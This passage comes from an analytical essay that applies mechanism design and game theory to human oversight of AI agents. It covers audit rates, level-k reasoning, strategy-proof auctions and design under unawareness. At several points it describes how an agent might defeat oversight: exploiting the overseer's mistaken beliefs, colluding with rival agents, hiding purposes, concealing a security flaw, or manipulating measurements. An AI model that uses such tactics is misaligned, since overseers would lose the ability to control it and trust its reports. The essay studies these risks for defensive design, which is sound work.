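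An overseer can still use more general conclusions from such models. Researchers can compare rules across many possible gaps in an overseer's knowledge, and she can apply the results without knowing which gap she has. For instance, a list of permitted actions has an advantage over a list of forbidden ones, whatever the unknown action turns out to be.

Game theorists also have a concept for stable situations in which some players are wrong. In a self-confirming equilibrium, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993, each player does what is best given her beliefs, and nothing she observes contradicts them. She may still be wrong about what would happen if she acted differently. The inspection game allows at least two situations of this kind:

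- A suspicious overseer audits every time because she believes that the agent would cheat at any lower rate. The agent complies, so she never finds out that 21% would be enough. She loses 1 per round instead of 0.21.
- A trusting overseer never audits because she believes that the agent is honest. It cheats every time and she loses 10 per round. If the harm takes years to appear, nothing she sees in the meantime contradicts her belief.

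A long period without surprises is therefore weak evidence that an overseer understands the game. To test her beliefs, she has to do something that looks wasteful if those beliefs are true. The trusting overseer could audit a random 5% of rounds, at a cost of 0.05 per round. If the agent kept cheating, she would have about a 95% chance of catching it within 60 rounds.

### Rejecting rules that can't work

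Equilibrium analysis is more reliable when the overseer uses it to reject a rule than when she uses it to approve one. Suppose she is considering an audit rate of 15%, at which cheating would give the agent an average payoff of 0.5 and complying would give it 0. If the agent also has actions she has never thought of, it may do something other than cheat in the ordinary way, but it still has no reason to comply. An incomplete list of actions can therefore lead her to approve a rule that won't work, but not to reject one that would have made the agent comply, as long as she is right about the payoffs of the actions on her list.

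Rejecting a rule also takes less reasoning than approving one, because the overseer needs only one profitable way to break it, while approving it means ruling out every such way. A tester or another AI agent can show her the flaw, so she only has to check that it is real.

Some goals fail this kind of test under every possible rule. *Mechanism design with level-k types* (Kneeland, 2017) gives an example with a seller whose cost is 2 or 6 and a buyer who values the item at 3 or 7. All combinations are equally likely, and each side knows only its own figure. The designer wants them to trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, without a subsidy and without either side losing money.

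A buyer who values the item at 3 and a seller whose cost is 6 have no reason to lie, so the designer can leave them with no profit and set their prices at 3 and 6. That leaves the price *p* for a buyer at 7 and a seller at 2:

1. If the buyer is honest, she gains 7 − *p* half the time and 1 the other half. If she claims to value the item at 3, she gains 4 half the time and nothing otherwise. Honesty is at least as good only if *p* is 4 or less.
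2. If the seller is honest, he gains *p* − 2 half the time and 1 the other half. If he claims a cost of 6, he gains 4 half the time and nothing otherwise. Honesty is at least as good only if *p* is 5 or more.

*Level-k Mechanism Design* (de Clippel, Saran and Serrano, 2016) shows that people who reason only a step or two ahead are mostly no easier to design for, even though equilibrium assumes so much about players' reasoning. The paper considers a designer who doesn't know how many steps each player takes (the player's level) and wants the same outcome at every combination of levels from 1 up to some limit of at least 2. Any rule that achieves this must pass a slightly stricter form of the equilibrium test, which is that nobody can expect to gain by misreporting their private information while the others are honest.

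A level-2 player expects to face level-1 players, and the rule has to produce the intended outcome against them. She therefore expects the intended outcome if she plays her part, and the outcome intended for somebody with different information if she imitates that person. If she prefers that second outcome, she will imitate. The result holds even if the designer can choose how level-0 players behave.

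Rubbini (2023), in *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations*, extends the equilibrium test to a broad class of theories in which players may be wrong about each other, except those in which a player may fail to notice that she could gain by imitating someone else. So if a designer insists on one outcome, the test rules out much the same goals whether the players reason two steps ahead or without limit.

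A designer who cares only about whether trade happens, not the price, has more freedom. A level-2 buyer expects a level-1 seller, and a level-2 seller expects a level-1 buyer. The designer can ask the traders for their levels and set *p* at 4 when a level-2 buyer meets a level-1 seller, and at 5 when a level-1 buyer meets a level-2 seller. Both level-2 traders then expect a price that gives them a reason to be honest. Kneeland proves that some rule of this kind always achieves efficient trade between a buyer and a seller, whatever their levels.

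Such a rule works by exploiting the traders' mistaken beliefs about each other. When a human oversees a capable AI agent, the overseer may well be the one with mistaken beliefs. An agent that helps write the rules could exploit those beliefs in the same way.

### Rules that need no forecast

The overseer could instead look for a rule under which the players don't have to predict each other. Suppose she wants to give a job to whichever of two AI agents can do it more cheaply. The job would cost agent A 30 and agent B 50. She knows neither figure, so she asks for bids.

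If the lowest bidder gets the job and is paid its own bid, each agent wants to bid just below the other. Suppose the job would cost agent A 30 and agent B 50. A might expect B to bid 80, and so bid 79. If B actually bids 60, B wins and the overseer pays 60, although A could have done the job for 30. To predict the result, the overseer would have to know what each agent expects the other to bid.

If the lowest bidder gets the job but receives the *other* agent's bid, A can ignore B completely. Its best bid is its own cost, whatever B does:

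| B's bid | A bids 20 | A bids 30 (its cost) | A bids 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | A wins and loses 5 | A gets 0 | A gets 0 |
| 40 | A wins and gains 10 | A wins and gains 10 | A gets 0 |
| 60 | A wins and gains 30 | A wins and gains 30 | A wins and gains 30 |

Both agents therefore bid their costs, A gets the job, and the overseer pays 50. Bidding its cost is a dominant strategy for each agent, meaning it is best whatever the other does. The overseer doesn't need to know how many steps of reasoning either agent uses.

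People often fail to see that a strategy is dominant, because they have to compare the outcomes case by case. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2015) identifies rules that make dominance easier to see. A strategy is *obviously* dominant if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative, counting from the point where the two strategies first differ. An overseer assigning a job to one of two agents can meet this standard with a falling price, but not with sealed bids. The overseer starts high and lowers the price until one agent drops out, and the other gets the job at that price. At a price of 60, an agent with a cost of 30 gets 0 if it drops out and at least 0 if it stays in until 30, so it can immediately see that it should stay. In Li's experiment, people chose the dominant strategy significantly more often under obviously strategy-proof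 rules, even after several rounds of practice.

Language models showed a similar pattern in Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents*. Four models made mistakes in sealed-bid auctions and did better when the price moved step by step. Explaining what would happen in each case also helped, while asking them to think about other bidders' beliefs made them play worse. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Zhu and colleagues expect the strongest models to master such auctions before long. An agent that out-reasons its overseer would presumably find a dominant strategy even if it weren't obvious.

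Obvious rules have another advantage that doesn't depend on the agent's limits. Li proves that they are exactly the rules a designer can carry out when each participant can check only its own dealings with the designer. With sealed bids, A has to trust the overseer not to invent a bid of 31 and pay A barely more than its cost of 30. With a falling price, A can stay in until the price reaches 30, whether or not B exists. This matters for AI agents because people control much of what the agents perceive.

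But these rules make the agents' bids predictable, but not the work they do after winning. Suppose a third agent has a cost of 50 and secretly values access to the company's systems at 40. It honestly bids its net cost of 10, wins the job and receives 30, so the overseer has given access to the agent that wants it most.

The agents can also act outside the rule. If A and B can pay each other, B can bid 200 so that A receives 200, and they can share the profit. Li notes that such analysis assumes the rule describes everything the players can do, so nobody can pay a rival afterwards or throw a brick through a rival's window. Li also proves that with three or more participants, no obviously strategy-proof rule can carry out Top Trading Cycles, a standard method for exchanging goods without money.

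### Giving the overseer the easy part

Sometimes no useful rule lets each player ignore the others. For these cases, Börgers and Li (2018), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, suggest a weaker standard called strategic simplicity, under which a player may have to consider what the others want, but not what they believe about her or each other.

Their example is a price cap. The designer sets a maximum price, the seller may lower it, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The buyer only needs to know what the item is worth to her. The seller has to estimate what it is worth to the buyer, but not what the buyer believes about the seller. In a double auction, both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The seller has to guess the buyer's bid, which depends on the buyer's guess about the seller's price, and so on. If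 values are evenly distributed between 0 and 1 and level-0 players choose prices at random, a buyer who values the item at 1 bids about 0.67 at level 1 and 0.78 at level 2.

An overseer could take the buyer's role and leave the forecasting to the agent. She would set limits, let the agent propose terms within them, and accept or refuse. She wouldn't need to reason as far ahead as the agent, but she would need to know what its proposal was worth to her, which is hard if she can't judge the quality of its work.

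She could also post a single price that each side takes or leaves. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) studies rules that ask traders for their values and give them a reason to report honestly. When nobody can observe how many steps the traders reason, a posted price is generally the best such rule. It loses some good trades, but few if values are spread roughly evenly. With values between 0 and 1, a price of 0.5 yields an average total gain of 0.125, compared with about 0.141 for the best rule in equilibrium.

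### Guarantees without prediction

An overseer doesn't have to know what the agent will do if she can accept any action it might take. *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?* (Li and Dworczak, 2024) shows that a designer can even gain by confusing the participants.

In the paper's example, a platform earns a fee of 1/3 whenever two traders exchange an asset. Trader A values it at 0 or 2/3, and trader B at 1/3 or 1. The platform asks A whether she will sell at 0. If she refuses, it asks B whether she will sell at 1/3. If B also refuses, there is no trade. Each trader has an obviously dominant answer, but they fail to trade when both have their higher values, which happens 40% of the time. The platform earns 0.2 on average.

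The platform could add another step and ask A whether she will sell at 2/3. A trader who values the asset at 0 then no longer knows how to answer the first question. If she refuses, she may later sell for 2/3, or have to buy an asset worthless to her and lose 2/3. The platform can't predict what she will do, but some trade always takes place, so it earns 1/3 every time.

Li and Dworczak point out that the designer's guarantee can only improve if participants are more sophisticated than she assumed, because she has prepared for every strategy a less sophisticated player might choose, and a more sophisticated player rules out some of those. In the inspection game, an overseer who always audits is just as safe from a more sophisticated agent, if audits stop every kind of harm. Carroll's linear contract also covers actions the overseer hasn't listed, if its assumptions about harm and measurement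 hold.

### Who is limited in these models?

In most of this research, the participants' reasoning is limited and the designer knows the game well. The designer in de Clippel and colleagues doesn't know the players' levels of reasoning, but she knows their possible preferences and how likely each one is. Li and Dworczak's designer also knows the probability of each valuation. Rubbini's planner has an accurate model of the players' payoffs and beliefs, and is unsure only how they will play. An overseer of capable AI agents may lack all of this knowledge.

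Theories of players with limited reasoning don't solve this problem, because they give an overseer who knows she is outmatched no model of the agent to respond to. A level-*k* player always expects a less sophisticated opponent. *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (Levin and Zhang, 2022) lets a player believe that her opponent may be as sophisticated as she is, but never more so. Alaoui and Penta let a player face a more sophisticated opponent, but she can then reason only up to her own limit.

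The level-*k* approach also needs an assumption about how level-0 players behave. One of the rules in de Clippel and colleagues asks each player to send a number between −1 and 1 with her report. The rule works if level-0 players choose the number at random, but de Clippel and colleagues concede that zero may be an obvious choice, which could make the rule fail. Level-0 behavior is even less clear for AI agents. Teo found that a model's guesses fitted two different assumptions about it.

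The mismatch is smaller when the people who design the rules are not the ones who apply them. A well-equipped team might design a review process that a tired employee carries out. This research studies participants like that employee, who have limited time and foresight. Simple rules could help her even if they do nothing to restrain the agent.

A few economists do model a designer with limits. *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) considers a designer who is unaware of some possibilities. She can't list every situation, so she can't commit to an outcome for each one, but she can commit to outcomes with a property such as efficiency. Participants first report what they know. The designer then tells everyone about the possibilities they raised, and the participants revise their reports.

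The process reaches the outcome with the highest total value given everything any participant is aware of. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025), by the same economists, adapts the two-bidder procurement auction described above to complex projects that nobody can fully specify in advance.

This comes close to what an overseer needs, but it assumes that each participant can judge what an option is worth to her once she knows about it. If an agent reveals a new way to speed up a program but conceals that it creates a security flaw, the overseer will overvalue it. The procedure also can't uncover a possibility that no participant has thought of.

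### How the approaches compare

| Approach | What the overseer must know | What she is guaranteed | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with commitment | the agent's payoffs, all its actions and its best response to every rule | almost the highest payoff that any rule can give her | small errors about payoffs; a single missing action |
| Dominant-strategy and obviously strategy-proof rules | everything the agents can do, inside and outside the rule | honest answers are best for each agent, whatever it expects of others | collusion; hidden purposes; many goals are out of reach |
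| Strategically simple rules | all actions, and what each proposal is worth to her | nobody has to guess what others believe | proposals she can't evaluate |
| Level-*k* design and design without rational expectations | payoffs, their probabilities, and how players form expectations | the intended outcome at every level covered | a wrong starting point; unlisted actions |
| Self-confirming equilibrium | what she has observed so far | nothing; the concept describes which mistakes can last | it can't tell her whether she is making one |
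| Worst-case design | a limit on the harm, and a reliable measure of results | a minimum payoff | unlimited harm; manipulated measurements |
| Design under unawareness | what each option is worth to her once somebody reveals it | the best outcome given what all participants are aware of | options whose consequences only the agent understands |

Every approach that guarantees the overseer something about the outcome requires some knowledge of what can happen. Worst-case design requires the least detail, since it replaces the list of possible actions with a limit on the damage. The overseer may be able to set this limit, for example by restricting the money or systems an agent can reach, instead of having to discover it.

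### The case for and against equilibrium analysis

According to Crawford, the economist Eric Maskin argued in 2011 that the weaknesses of equilibrium analysis matter far less in designing rules than elsewhere, because the designer can often choose the game. She can pick one with a single equilibrium, or one in which players can find the equilibrium by ruling out bad strategies step by step.

Crawford replies that, in experiments, neither property ensures that people play the equilibrium at their first attempt. People often learn to play it with experience, but a new rule creates a new game, and the rule may have to work the first time. This objection is especially serious for an overseer who can't tolerate even one failure.

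He also separates four assumptions that equilibrium analysis combines: players choose what is best given their beliefs, they all think in the same way, their beliefs are predictable, and their beliefs are correct. The evidence from people casts most doubt on the assumptions that players think in the same way and that their beliefs are correct, and a gap in sophistication between an overseer and an agent would violate the same two.

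Recent work on AI supports both sides. If Rauba and colleagues (2026) are right that training makes AI agents optimizers, it is more reasonable to assume that an agent chooses what is best for it. Kovařík and colleagues (2025) also show, in their analysis of testing, that working out a strategic system's best response can expose a weak test without predicting what any particular model will do.

Brunnermeier's 2026 argument about asymmetric understanding is a stronger objection to equilibrium analysis, because it implies that the overseer may be solving a different game from the one the agent is playing.

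The objection shows that overseers should not approve a rule only because it works in equilibrium. It is weaker when equilibrium analysis is used to reject a rule, because if the agent can gain by breaking the rule in a way the overseer already understands, it can still do so in the larger game.
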